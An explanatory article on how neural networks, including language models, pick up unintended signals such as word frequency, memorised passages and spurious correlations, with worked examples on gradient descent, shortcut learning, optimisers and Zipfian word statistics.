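# Unintended signals that neural networks learn from training data: word frequency, verbatim text and spurious correlations

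## What a network is trained to do, and which signals count as unintended

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers collect examples of a task and run a procedure called gradient descent, which changes the weights little by little so that the network's outputs come closer to the answers in the examples. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from those answers. The network can learn any regularity in the examples that helps lower this loss, and a regularity that the developers did not mean it to learn is an unintended signal. For example, a network that sorts photographs may come to treat grass as a sign of cows, and a network that writes text may favour a word merely because it is common, or memorise a paragraph of its training data word for word.

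### Predicting the next token

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting what comes next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea to a game that Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text letter by letter and is told the right letter after each mistake. Language models are trained in much the same way, over trillions of predictions.

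The model's unit is the token, a word or a part of a word. English words mostly correspond to one token each, while other languages break into smaller pieces: Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. In the larger models that the K2 Team (2026) describe in *K2-Horizon*, a report on a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, it has 250,624 entries. At each position in a text the network computes a score z for every entry, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

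p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

After "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and spread the rest over the remaining vocabulary.

The text itself supplies the right answer, which is the next token. The loss at that position is the cross-entropy, which for next-token prediction reduces to −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. The loss therefore depends only on p, not on how the network arrived at it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.30 gives a loss of 1.2. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

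Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. For each weight w, an algorithm (backpropagation) works out the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall if w alone changed slightly. The update is

w ← w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers choose. Every weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, and the weights with the largest effect on the loss move furthest.

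*Logistic Regression*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives an example that can be worked by hand. A classifier decides whether a review is favourable from two inputs, the number of positive words (3) and the number of negative words (2). It has a weight for each input and a constant, all starting at zero, so it initially gives "favourable" a probability of 0.5. The review is favourable. With η at 0.1, one step moves the weight on positive words to 0.15, the weight on negative words to 0.10 and the constant to 0.05. The probability of the right answer rises to about 0.67, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.40.

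The weight on negative words also went up. After this single step, the classifier treats negative words as evidence of a favourable review, only because two of them were present when the right answer was "favourable". In a normal collection of reviews, later steps soon correct the error by pushing the weight back down, because negative words appear mostly in unfavourable reviews. If negative words had accompanied the answer "favourable" throughout the data, no later step would have pushed their weight down, and it would have kept growing alongside the useful one.

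### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in stages, and the first, pretraining, takes most of the computing power. The network starts from random weights and predicts tokens across a huge, loosely curated collection of web pages, books, code and, increasingly, text that other models wrote. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage. The weights cannot hold all of the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model whose weights fill about 32 gigabytes and whose training text fills about 7 terabytes. Most of what such a network learns must therefore be patterns that apply to many texts, though it may also store some particular texts.

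Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on a smaller, more selective data set. It may use the same next-token loss, for instance on medical text or on instructions paired with good responses. Later stages often use other measures of success instead. Developers may show the network pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raise the probability of the preferred one, or they may reward the network whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct. The K2 Team, for example, trained separate copies of their largest model for five areas of work, rewarded successful behaviour in each, merged the copies, and finished with a round of ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations. A network can still learn unintended signals during fine-tuning. If the preferred answers in a data set happen to be longer, for instance, training can reinforce length.

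### Several ways to predict one word

*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the first line of a nursery rhyme to illustrate the cycle of guessing, checking and updating. In a slightly longer piece of the same rhyme, "Mary had a little lamb, its fleece was white as snow," quite different kinds of information would help a network predict the last word, treated here as one token.

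The network could have learned that "snow" is a fairly common word, more common than "gypsum". It could have learned enough grammar to predict something like a noun after "as", which rules out "were" and "of". It could have learned that "snow" often appears near "white". It could have learned a fact about the world, that the comparison needs something white. It could also have stored the rhyme. The table gives invented but plausible figures for these, adding one kind of information at a time.

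| Information available to the network | Probability of "snow" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None: all 250,624 tokens equally likely | 1 in 250,624 | 12.4 |
| Overall frequency of the word | 1 in 20,000 | 9.9 |
| + grammar | 1 in 4,000 | 8.3 |
| + "white" nearby | 1 in 50 | 3.9 |
| + knowledge that snow is white | 1 in 4 | 1.4 |
| + the exact rhyme | 98 in 100 | 0.02 |

The kinds overlap, so a different order would give each a different share of the credit. For example, a network that has stored the rhyme gains almost nothing here from also knowing the colour of snow. The kinds can also favour different predictions. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the opening of the same rhyme. After "Mary had a little", a good model gives "the" a low probability, even though it is a very common word, because the grammar calls for a noun.

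Nobody could tell from the loss on the rhyme itself which kind of information a network was using, but a small change to the text shows the difference. After "its fleece was not white at all, it was black as", knowledge of the world favours "coal" or "soot". A network that relies on which words often appear together will still raise the probability of "snow", because "white" is nearby.

### Three kinds of unintended signal

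Developers hope a language model will learn grammar and knowledge of the world from text. The other entries in the table correspond to the three kinds of unintended signal.

*Word frequency* is a property of single words, so a network can use it without context by giving common tokens a higher score everywhere. The gain on any one prediction is modest, but it is available at every position in the training data.

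*Verbatim text* is a property of whole passages. Memorizing a passage lowers the loss only when that passage or a near copy appears again, but it can then remove almost all of the loss on that text.

A *spurious correlation* occurs when some feature of the input tends to appear with the right answer but is not what makes the answer right. A feature is any property of the input that a network can use for prediction, such as a patch of green in a photograph or the word "not" in a sentence. In text, the correlation is often between two words or names that appear in the same passages, which is called co-occurrence. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that" followed by "he". A model trained on many such sentences may learn to associate professors with men, and this association improves its predictions within that body of text.

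The boundaries between these types of signal are not sharp. The stock phrase "white as snow" could count as a very short stored passage or as a strong link between two words. The distinction still matters in practice because removing duplicate pages from the training data directly targets stored passages but does much less about correlations such as the one between professors and pronouns.

Researchers have mostly studied these signals separately. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) discuss social bias, memorisation and networks' preference for simple patterns in separate case studies, but argue that all three should be explained in the same way, by showing how data, training objective and optimisation together produced the behaviour.

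### Core and spurious features

Whether a signal helps or hurts a network depends on the data it is used on. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, with its particular patterns and proportions. The test distribution is the source of the examples used to test the network. Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of their data, so both distributions are the same. Such a test exposes a network that has only memorized its training examples, since memorization doesn't help on new ones, but it doesn't expose reliance on a pattern that runs through all the data, because the test set contains that pattern too.

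Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy problem to show that different rules can fit the same training data. The task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. At least three rules therefore solve the task, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or position. All three also work on a randomly chosen test set, because it has the same arrangement. Only an out-of-distribution test, on pictures that differ systematically from the training data, can tell the rules apart. The position rule fails when the shapes are moved, and the pixel rule fails when their sizes are varied.

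Shape is the core feature here, the one that still predicts the right answer when conditions change. Position and size are spurious features, and a network that relies on them uses a shortcut. Researchers use these terms loosely. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), "spurious" and "shortcut" are largely synonyms, though "spurious" tends to stress an accident in the data and "shortcut" how easily a network learns the feature. The paper also distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how well it predicts the answer, from its availability, how easily a network can pick it up.

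For a stricter definition one can turn to *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Write y for the right answer. A feature is spurious if it adds information about y beyond the core feature during training, and adds none once the network is in use:

- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in use, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

This definition is precise but too narrow to cover the stars and moons example. Shape fully determines the answer there, so position adds no information even in training, yet a network could rely on position alone. The looser definition, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not in general, covers both cases.

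Stored text is hard to classify under this scheme. It should not help a model on a fresh test set, but Jurafsky and Martin describe an exception. Test questions on public web pages can end up in the training data, and a model that has stored them will score better than its ability warrants.

### Unintended by whom

Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The training loss, −log p, does not measure whether a network learned the solution its developers wanted. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that many different weight settings can reach an equally low loss and still behave differently outside the training distribution, so a low loss does not guarantee that the network learned what its designers intended.

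The same signal can therefore be wanted in one use and unwanted in another. A lawyer who asks for the text of a statute wants it word for word. Carlini and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a user types "My social security number is" and gets a stranger's number as the completion. In both cases the network has reproduced text it memorized. Word frequency is also useful in some cases, such as a phone keyboard that suggests common words. But a system that answers medical questions should not name a disease because people write about it a lot, although how often the disease occurs in patients would be good evidence.

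Definitions of unintended memorisation differ. Carlini and colleagues call memorisation unintended when the data are irrelevant to the task and do not improve accuracy, such as a random number in somebody's e-mail. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies the term to any reproduction of training data in a model's output, which would include the statute. Morris and colleagues distinguish information about a particular data set from information about the process that generated the data. They point out that a model that correctly gives the 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have seen them or worked them out, and that one cannot tell which from the output alone.

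Unintended signals are not always harmful. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A network that stores the penguin as an exception can keep its general rule about birds intact, whereas changing the rule to fit penguins might make the network wrong about other birds.

### Looking inside with a linear probe

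Since the loss and the usual test set can both miss an unintended signal, researchers also examine the network's internal state. As a network processes text it represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which each layer of the network revises in turn. In the largest K2-Horizon model the list has 6,144 numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property off such a vector, for example whether the current word is rare. It has the same form as the review classifier above:

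p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers run the network on words whose frequency they know, save the vectors, and train only w and b. They then test the probe on words not used in training. If it does well, the vectors contain information about word frequency that a weighted sum can extract.

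A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. A vector can encode word frequency even if no later layer uses it. To test whether the network does, researchers have to alter the vector along the direction the probe found and see whether the network's predictions change.

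## Why gradient descent learns from many features at once

Gradient descent gives some influence to any feature that accompanies the right answer, such as the negative words in the previous section's review classifier, even if another feature would have been enough. A model with only two inputs shows how much influence each input gains.

### Two features that always match the label

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the input consist of a core feature x₁ = a₁y and a spurious feature x₂ = a₂y. Both features match the label in every training example, and the amplitudes a₁ and a₂ set their sizes. The model outputs f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the sign of f is its answer. Both weights start at zero. Training minimizes the squared loss, ½(f − y)², because its algebra is simpler than that of cross-entropy.

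On every example, the slope of the loss with respect to w_i is

−a_i × (1 − a₁w₁ − a₂w₂)

The bracket is the same for both weights, so they grow in the fixed ratio a₁ to a₂. They stop growing when the bracket reaches zero, which gives

w_i = a_i / (a₁² + a₂²)

contribution of feature i to the output = a_i w_i = a_i² / (a₁² + a₂²)

A feature's amplitude affects its contribution to the output twice, first by setting how fast its weight grows and then by multiplying that weight. If the core feature has amplitude 1 and the spurious feature has amplitude 2, the weights end at 0.2 and 0.4, and the features contribute 0.2 and 0.8 of the output. The training loss is zero. When the spurious feature flips sign, the output for a positive example becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is wrong. A model with weights 1 and 0 would also have zero training loss and would still be correct after the flip, but gradient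 descent starting from zero weights doesn't reach it.

The same holds for any number of such features. Each contributes a share equal to its squared amplitude divided by the sum of all the squared amplitudes, so every feature contributes something.

Gradient descent has found the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data. That sum is 0.20 here, compared with 0.25 for using the spurious feature alone and 1 for using the core feature alone. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would favour a single feature instead. The absolute weights add up to 0.6 for the mixture, 1 for the core feature alone and 0.5 for the spurious feature alone. In this example the penalty therefore favours the spurious feature, because the largest feature needs the smallest weight.

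Some networks behave as if they had such a penalty even though nobody added one. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) describes a network in which each weight is a product of several trainable numbers that start near zero. Each product grows in proportion to its size, so a weight that gets ahead early pulls further ahead. With two numbers per product, the same amplitudes, and both products starting at one millionth, the spurious weight ends at about 0.5 and the core weight at about 0.0007. How evenly a network trained by gradient descent relies on its features therefore depends on how the network is built.

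### A spurious feature that sometimes fails

Features that match the label every time are rare. Suppose now that the spurious feature matches in 95% of examples and has the opposite sign in the other 5%, while the core feature still always matches. Only one pair of weights now gives zero loss, 1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one. Gradient descent will get there eventually, and the curvature matrix, which holds the average products of the inputs, determines how long it takes:

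[[1, 1.8], [1.8, 4]]

The 1.8 is the amplitude, 2, times 0.9, which is 0.95 − 0.05. Along an eigenvector of this matrix, the error in the weights shrinks without changing direction, at a rate given by the eigenvalue. The larger eigenvalue is about 4.84, and its direction raises both weights, the spurious one by about twice as much. The smaller is about 0.16, and its direction raises the core weight while lowering the spurious one. The error along each direction falls as exp(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t, called gradient-flow time, is the learning rate times the number of steps when the steps are very small. The network therefore learns to use both features about 31 times as fast as it learns to use the core feature instead of the spurious one.

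| Time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Output on matching examples | Output on conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.87 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.95 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The outputs in the table are for a label of +1. By t = 1 the loss has dropped by about 91%, yet the model still gets every conflicting example wrong. It first gets them right at about t = 2.9, or roughly 295 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Stopping training when the loss curve flattened would leave a model that relied mainly on the shortcut.

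The model corrects itself because the examples it already gets right contribute less and less to the weight updates. The conflicting examples account for 5% of the total error at the start and 58% by t = 1. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes the same mechanism for larger networks. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the few examples that contradict it dominate the gradient, and a sufficiently capable network can then overcome its initial bias toward the shortcut.

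A simple condition tells which weight grows faster at first. If the spurious feature has strength β_s and matches the label with probability α, and the core feature has strength β_c, the spurious weight leads when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 1. With these amplitudes, any spurious feature that matches the label more than 75% of the time would lead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses this condition. In simulations of the same two-feature model, the learning of the conflicting examples changed as predicted once the condition held.

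### The neural tangent kernel

A large network has millions of weights or more, but a similar calculation works if we track its outputs instead of its weights. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For each weight, we multiply the slopes of the two outputs with respect to that weight, then add up the products across all the weights.

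In the two-feature model, the kernel is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. Among examples with the label +1, it is 1 + 4 = 5 for two matching examples and 1 − 4 = −3 for a matching and a conflicting one. A step that raises the output on the matching example by 5 units therefore lowers it on the conflicting example by 3, although both have the same label.

For a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training. With the squared loss, the error along each of the kernel's eigenvectors then decays as

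exp(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and λ the eigenvalue. An eigenvector is now a pattern of outputs across the training examples, and the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. In the simplest word-prediction models these eigenvalues equal the frequencies of the words, as the next section explains.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, identified these patterns for data that fall into clusters of unequal size. If the clusters' centres are about equally far from the origin, a linear network learns the majority group's features first, because they have the largest eigenvalues. These features also keep a large influence after training has converged, whereas in the two-feature model the spurious weight shrank to zero.

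The difference comes from variation within the groups. If both inputs in the 95% example also carry random noise with variance 0.5, the best weights change from 1 and 0 to about 0.36 and 0.26. The output on a typical conflicting example is then 0.36 − 0.51 = −0.15, which is wrong, and longer training does not correct it. The same error occurs whenever the noise variance is above about 0.29. Once the core feature is noisy, the spurious feature provides extra evidence about the label in the training data, so removing it would raise the loss.

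Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident, which pushes the network towards large margins between the classes. Earlier work had attributed shortcuts to this pressure. A strong enough penalty on large outputs removes it, but Lim and colleagues proved that a linear network then reaches the same decision boundary as with the squared loss, and that boundary still favours the majority's features.

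Lim and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with two data sets. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, and most of the blonde people are women. In both, the answers a shortcut would give lined up better with the top eigenvectors than the true answers did. This supports the link between eigenvalues and preferences, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the shortcuts in advance, because the researchers identified them by inspecting the trained network's predictions.

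### Predictivity and availability

Amplitude is one form of what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* calls availability. The paper separates availability from predictivity by using artificial data in which the core feature gives the right answer 90% of the time, and varying the reliability of a second feature and its size in the input. It compares each network's reliance on the second feature with that of the statistically best classifier, since some reliance on a correlated feature may be justified.

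When the two features were equally reliable, networks relied more on the larger one. If the size difference was great enough, they did so even when the larger feature was less reliable. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. ResNet-18 showed the same bias on pictures of a square and a circle whose colours indicated the class. It relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was less reliable. In Waterbirds, classifiers relied on the background more than its reliability justified, and they recognised birds better when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour.

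The study reports hardly any such bias in linear models, while the larger feature has an 80% share of the output in the two-feature model. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the data and the measures differ. The study's features are imperfect and partly independent, so there is one best linear classifier, and changing a feature's amplitude only rescales its weight. When both features always match, as in the two-feature model, many weightings fit equally well, and amplitude determines which one the model learns. The study's proof covers only whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function, which is narrower than the feature's share of the output. In the study's linear model, rescaling changes only the function's overall size.

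The proof does show a bias once the network includes a ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network is more sensitive to the more available of two equally reliable features. The proof relies on several approximations, and the bias first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. The experiments are better evidence of its size.

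### Where the linear theory stops applying

The kernel calculation assumes that training barely changes how the network responds to its inputs. Practical networks have finite width, and their hidden layers develop new features as they train. The network has to construct a feature such as "this photograph shows a truck" from pixels, because no single input represents it with a fixed amplitude. It may never do so if an easier feature has already lowered the loss.

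*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with images that joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a small colour photograph from CIFAR. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. Four different image networks relied on the digit alone, although both halves should have contributed if the shares of the linear model carried over. A separate artificial data set had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Scrambling all the complex features left the network's score perfect, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. The paper calls this extreme simplicity bias, and measures simplicity by how many straight segments a classifier needs to separate the classes.

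The usual explanation is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). With cross-entropy, an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The gradient at p = 0.99 is therefore a fiftieth of what it was at p = 0.5. If the network uses the digit to reach 0.99 on every example before it has begun to recognise trucks, little gradient remains for learning about trucks. In the two-feature model, both weights could start growing at once because both features were present from the beginning.

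*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a classification task with two inputs in which a slight shift of the data points made it possible to separate the classes with one input alone. The network then ignored the other input. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting, including dropout and weight decay (a penalty on squared weights), didn't help.

A network can still learn the neglected half of the joined images. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a small network on these images, then trained new ones that could not use the directions the earlier ones had relied on most. Yunis found these directions with the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions and gives each a strength, called its singular value. After each round, Yunis recorded the three strongest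 input directions in every weight matrix and removed them from both the weights and the updates in later rounds.

Swapping the digits while keeping the labels shows whether a network uses the digits. In the early rounds, this made almost every answer wrong, while swapping the photographs changed almost nothing. In the later rounds, swapping the digits caused errors in fewer than half of the cases, and swapping the photographs caused errors in more than 60%. The photographs therefore contain a usable signal that ordinary training leaves unused. The method isn't a general remedy, however. Performance on ordinary joined images got worse, as expected when a network has to use the photographs, which are harder to learn from. The method also failed on larger image networks, where a related method that encourages several networks to form different internal representations did better.

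### Keeping both features

Networks learn both features when the easy one sometimes fails to predict the label. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters* with strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten entries and the spurious feature was the product of four others. Products of more entries are harder to learn, so the number of entries precisely controlled each feature's difficulty. The core feature always gave the label, and the spurious feature matched the label with probability λ.

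The network learned the four-entry product first, which slowed down the core feature. Qiu and colleagues calculated that once the network has learned the spurious feature fully, the gradient for the core feature shrinks by the factor

4λ(1 − λ)

The factor is 1 at λ = 0.5, when the spurious feature is useless. It falls to 0.36 at 0.9 and about 0.04 at 0.99. The gradient is then small but not zero, and with a constant supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 0.99. With limited data, slower learning led to worse results.

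A network can also learn the core and spurious features at the same time. This happened with another family of functions, in which the simple parts of a feature help the network learn the harder parts. Some methods train a network briefly, assume that it has learned only the shortcut, and use its mistakes to find the conflicting examples. That assumption can fail if the network learns both features together.

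After the network learned the core feature, the spurious feature faded when λ was about 0.6 but persisted when λ was high, even with a penalty on the weights. The loss helps to explain why. Suppose the core feature adds γ_c to the network's score for the right answer, and the spurious feature adds γ_s when the two agree and subtracts γ_s when they don't. For λ = 0.95, the value of γ_s that minimises the cross-entropy is 2.94 before the network has learned anything about the core feature, and is still about 1.47 when γ_c is large. By then the spurious feature rarely changes an answer, but it could do so on an unfamiliar input where the core feature is hard to detect.

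*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports the opposite behaviour, in which a network effectively "forgets" everything except the simple features. In that study, as with the joined images, the simple features were enough to classify the whole training set, whereas Qiu and colleagues' spurious feature left some errors that only the core feature could remove. A few conflicting examples can therefore determine whether a network learns one feature or two.

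In Qiu and colleagues' networks, mostly separate groups of neurons handled the two features. Last-layer retraining, which a later section covers, uses this separation. But those features depended on separate parts of the input, and in other networks the same neurons can carry both features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report an easy feature and a hard one independently. It reported both reliably on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Many of the units that carried information about the hard feature responded more strongly to the easy one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance, so the order of learning accounts for part of it.

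Features can share units in this way because a layer's state is a vector, and each feature can have its own direction in it. If features with values z₁ and z₂ lie along the unit-length directions u₁ and u₂, the state is

h = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

Reading the state along u₁ gives z₁ plus z₂ multiplied by the overlap u₁ · u₂. The overlap is zero when the two directions are at right angles. It is 0.5 when they are 60 degrees apart, so the reading of the first feature then includes half of the second. A later layer can cancel this interference between two features by reading along a different direction, but it cannot cancel all the interference at once if the earlier layer holds more features than it has dimensions. Removing the direction of an unintended signal may therefore also damage a useful feature. A researcher who examines only the directions with the most variance may also miss a feature that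 the network uses.

### The choice of optimiser

All of this assumed plain gradient descent, but developers now often train language models with other update rules. Muon, a newer rule, treats the update to each weight matrix as a set of directions with different strengths and sets all the strengths to about the same value. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a simplified version of Muon with gradient descent in networks with several linear layers and small starting weights. Gradient descent learns the directions one by one, starting with the strongest, while simplified Muon learns them all at once and at the same speed.

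The formulas that Jacobs and Burkholz give for a two-layer linear network make the difference concrete. Take two directions with target strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.001. Gradient descent is halfway to the first at time 2.1 and halfway to the second only at time 6.9. Muon finishes the weaker one first, at time 1.9, and the stronger one at 3.9. (The time units of the two methods are not comparable with each other.)

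Muon keeps a strong shortcut from delaying everything else, but Dragutinović and colleagues found that whether it helps a network resist shortcuts depends on the data. They added to each MNIST digit a single pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, the digit's shape was the stronger feature, and ordinary gradient descent on small batches of examples relied on the shape for longer, whereas Muon picked up the pixel early. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. On Yunis's joined images, where the digit is far easier to learn than the photograph, Muon was not enough to make the network use the photograph.

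Learning everything at once may also make a network generalize worse. In another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, a network had seven input sources and seven output destinations. Every pairing used the same simple mapping, but the network saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. When trained with gradient descent, it learned the shared mapping and handled the unseen pairings correctly, whereas with simplified Muon it stored each trained pairing separately and failed on the others.

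The theory that Muon learns directions in parallel assumes full-batch training, in which every update uses all the data. Real training uses small random batches, and Jacobs and Burkholz show that the resulting noise makes Muon learn stronger directions first again. Muon in effect keeps the sign of the gradient along each direction and discards its size, so without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both become 1. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each gradient before taking the sign, the results average about 0.08 and 0.16 over many steps, so the larger gradient again produces about twice the movement.

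Their evidence from larger networks is less direct. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only about 0.6%. In an image model, the effective rank of the matrices that compute attention rose by about 42% over the range of batch sizes. These results agree with the theory, but the experiments did not test whether smaller batches make a network more or less likely to use a shortcut.

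In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar order of learning in a simplified version of attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different tokens. Gradient descent learned features in order of their eigenvalues. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which needs more computation and favours weights that can change slightly without changing the loss much, learned the features at more even speeds. Training more often on the examples that models learn late had a similar effect, and improved the accuracy of fine-tuned language models on mathematics by up to 18% in relative terms. However, better accuracy on mathematics is not evidence that a model has stopped using a particular shortcut.

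### The amount of training data

More data can also change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, one could first send a rule for predicting them and then send whatever corrections the rule requires. The total length is

bits for the rule + N × average bits per label given the rule

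The best rule is the one with the shortest total description, counting both the rule and its errors. With few examples, a simple shortcut has the shortest total because the rule itself is short. Its errors add to the total as the number of examples grows, so a more complex and more accurate rule eventually has a shorter total.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, so encoding each label takes about 0.286 more bits. The core rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Its total description becomes shorter than the shortcut's after 900 / 0.286, or about 3,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, this takes about 11,100 examples.

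Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured digits that also carried small watermarks. They estimated the description length of each rule from how many examples a network needed to learn it when no other feature was informative. They used these estimates to predict how much data it would take for networks trained on all the features together to switch from one to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The account predicts a sudden switch because it assumes that each rule uses a single feature, but the networks switched gradually. It also assumes that some features need fewer examples than others, and the work on availability and eigenvalues is needed to explain why.

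The theory also predicts that more data can make a network less robust, and the experiments confirmed this. The watermarks were complicated to learn, but they predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the shape, but with more data they learned the watermarks, which would fail in a new setting. Collecting more data from the same sources therefore helps against simple, unreliable shortcuts, but it can lead networks to rely on complex features that are highly predictive only within those sources.

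Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network could adopt a complex rule after fewer fine-tuning examples, because it already contains part of what the rule needs and the remaining description is shorter. They trained all the networks in their experiments from random weights, so they did not test this prediction.

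## How word frequency enters a network during training

In any large body of text, a few words occur very often and most words occur rarely. Zipf's law describes the pattern: the k-th most common word occurs about 1/k as often as the most common one. In a vocabulary of d words, the k-th word's share of the text is then

π_k = 1 / (k × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

For 30,000 words, H is about 10.9. The most common word makes up 9.2% of the text, the 1,000th about 0.009%, and the last about three in every million words. The 2,500 most common words together make up 77%. Real text comes close to this. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found shares of 74.4% and 75.5% in two collections of web pages. The remaining words, called the long tail, make up about a quarter of the text, but each one rarely appears during training.

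The very first training step moves a network towards these frequencies. Suppose that each word has a score that does not depend on the context, and that all the scores start at zero, so every word has probability 1/d. With the cross-entropy loss, one step changes the score of word k by

η × (π_k − 1/d)

With 30,000 words, this update raises the score of the most common word by 0.092η and lowers the score of every word beyond about rank 2,760. The change due to word frequency is the same at every position, while the changes due to context vary between positions and partly cancel out over a batch of text.

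### The linear bigram model

Frequency also determines how fast a network learns what follows each word. The previous section showed that gradient descent first learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a model in which these eigenvalues are the word frequencies.

A bigram is a pair of neighbouring words, and the model predicts each word from the one before it. It has one weight, W_ij, for every current word i and next word j. Training minimises the squared loss, so the best value of W_ij is P(j | i), the fraction of the occurrences of i that have j after them. Only the positions where i is the current word affect its weights, and the slope of the loss is therefore

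π_i × (W_ij − P(j | i))

One step of gradient descent multiplies the error in W_ij by 1 − ηπ_i. All the weights share the learning rate η, and the most common word limits how large it can be, because the error for that word would grow with every step if η were above 2/π_1. At η = 1/π_1, that error disappears in a single step. Zipf's law makes π_k/π_1 equal to 1/k, so at this learning rate each step multiplies the error for the k-th most common word by 1 − 1/k.

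| Rank of the current word | Share of the text | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.92% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.092% | 69 |
| 1,000 | 0.0092% | 693 |
| 30,000 | 0.0003% | 20,800 |

While the model is still learning what follows the 30,000th word, it has long since finished with the common ones.

Kunstner and Bach also worked out how the total training time depends on the size of the vocabulary. Let ε be the fraction of the removable loss that is still left, where the removable loss is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. For Zipfian data, the number of gradient descent steps grows as

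d^(1 − ε)

A rough solution takes few training steps because common words account for much of the loss. A good solution requires ε close to zero, and the number of steps is then almost proportional to the vocabulary size. If the frequencies fell faster than 1/k, the number of steps would not depend on the vocabulary size, because rare words would contribute too little to the loss.

### Sign descent and Adam

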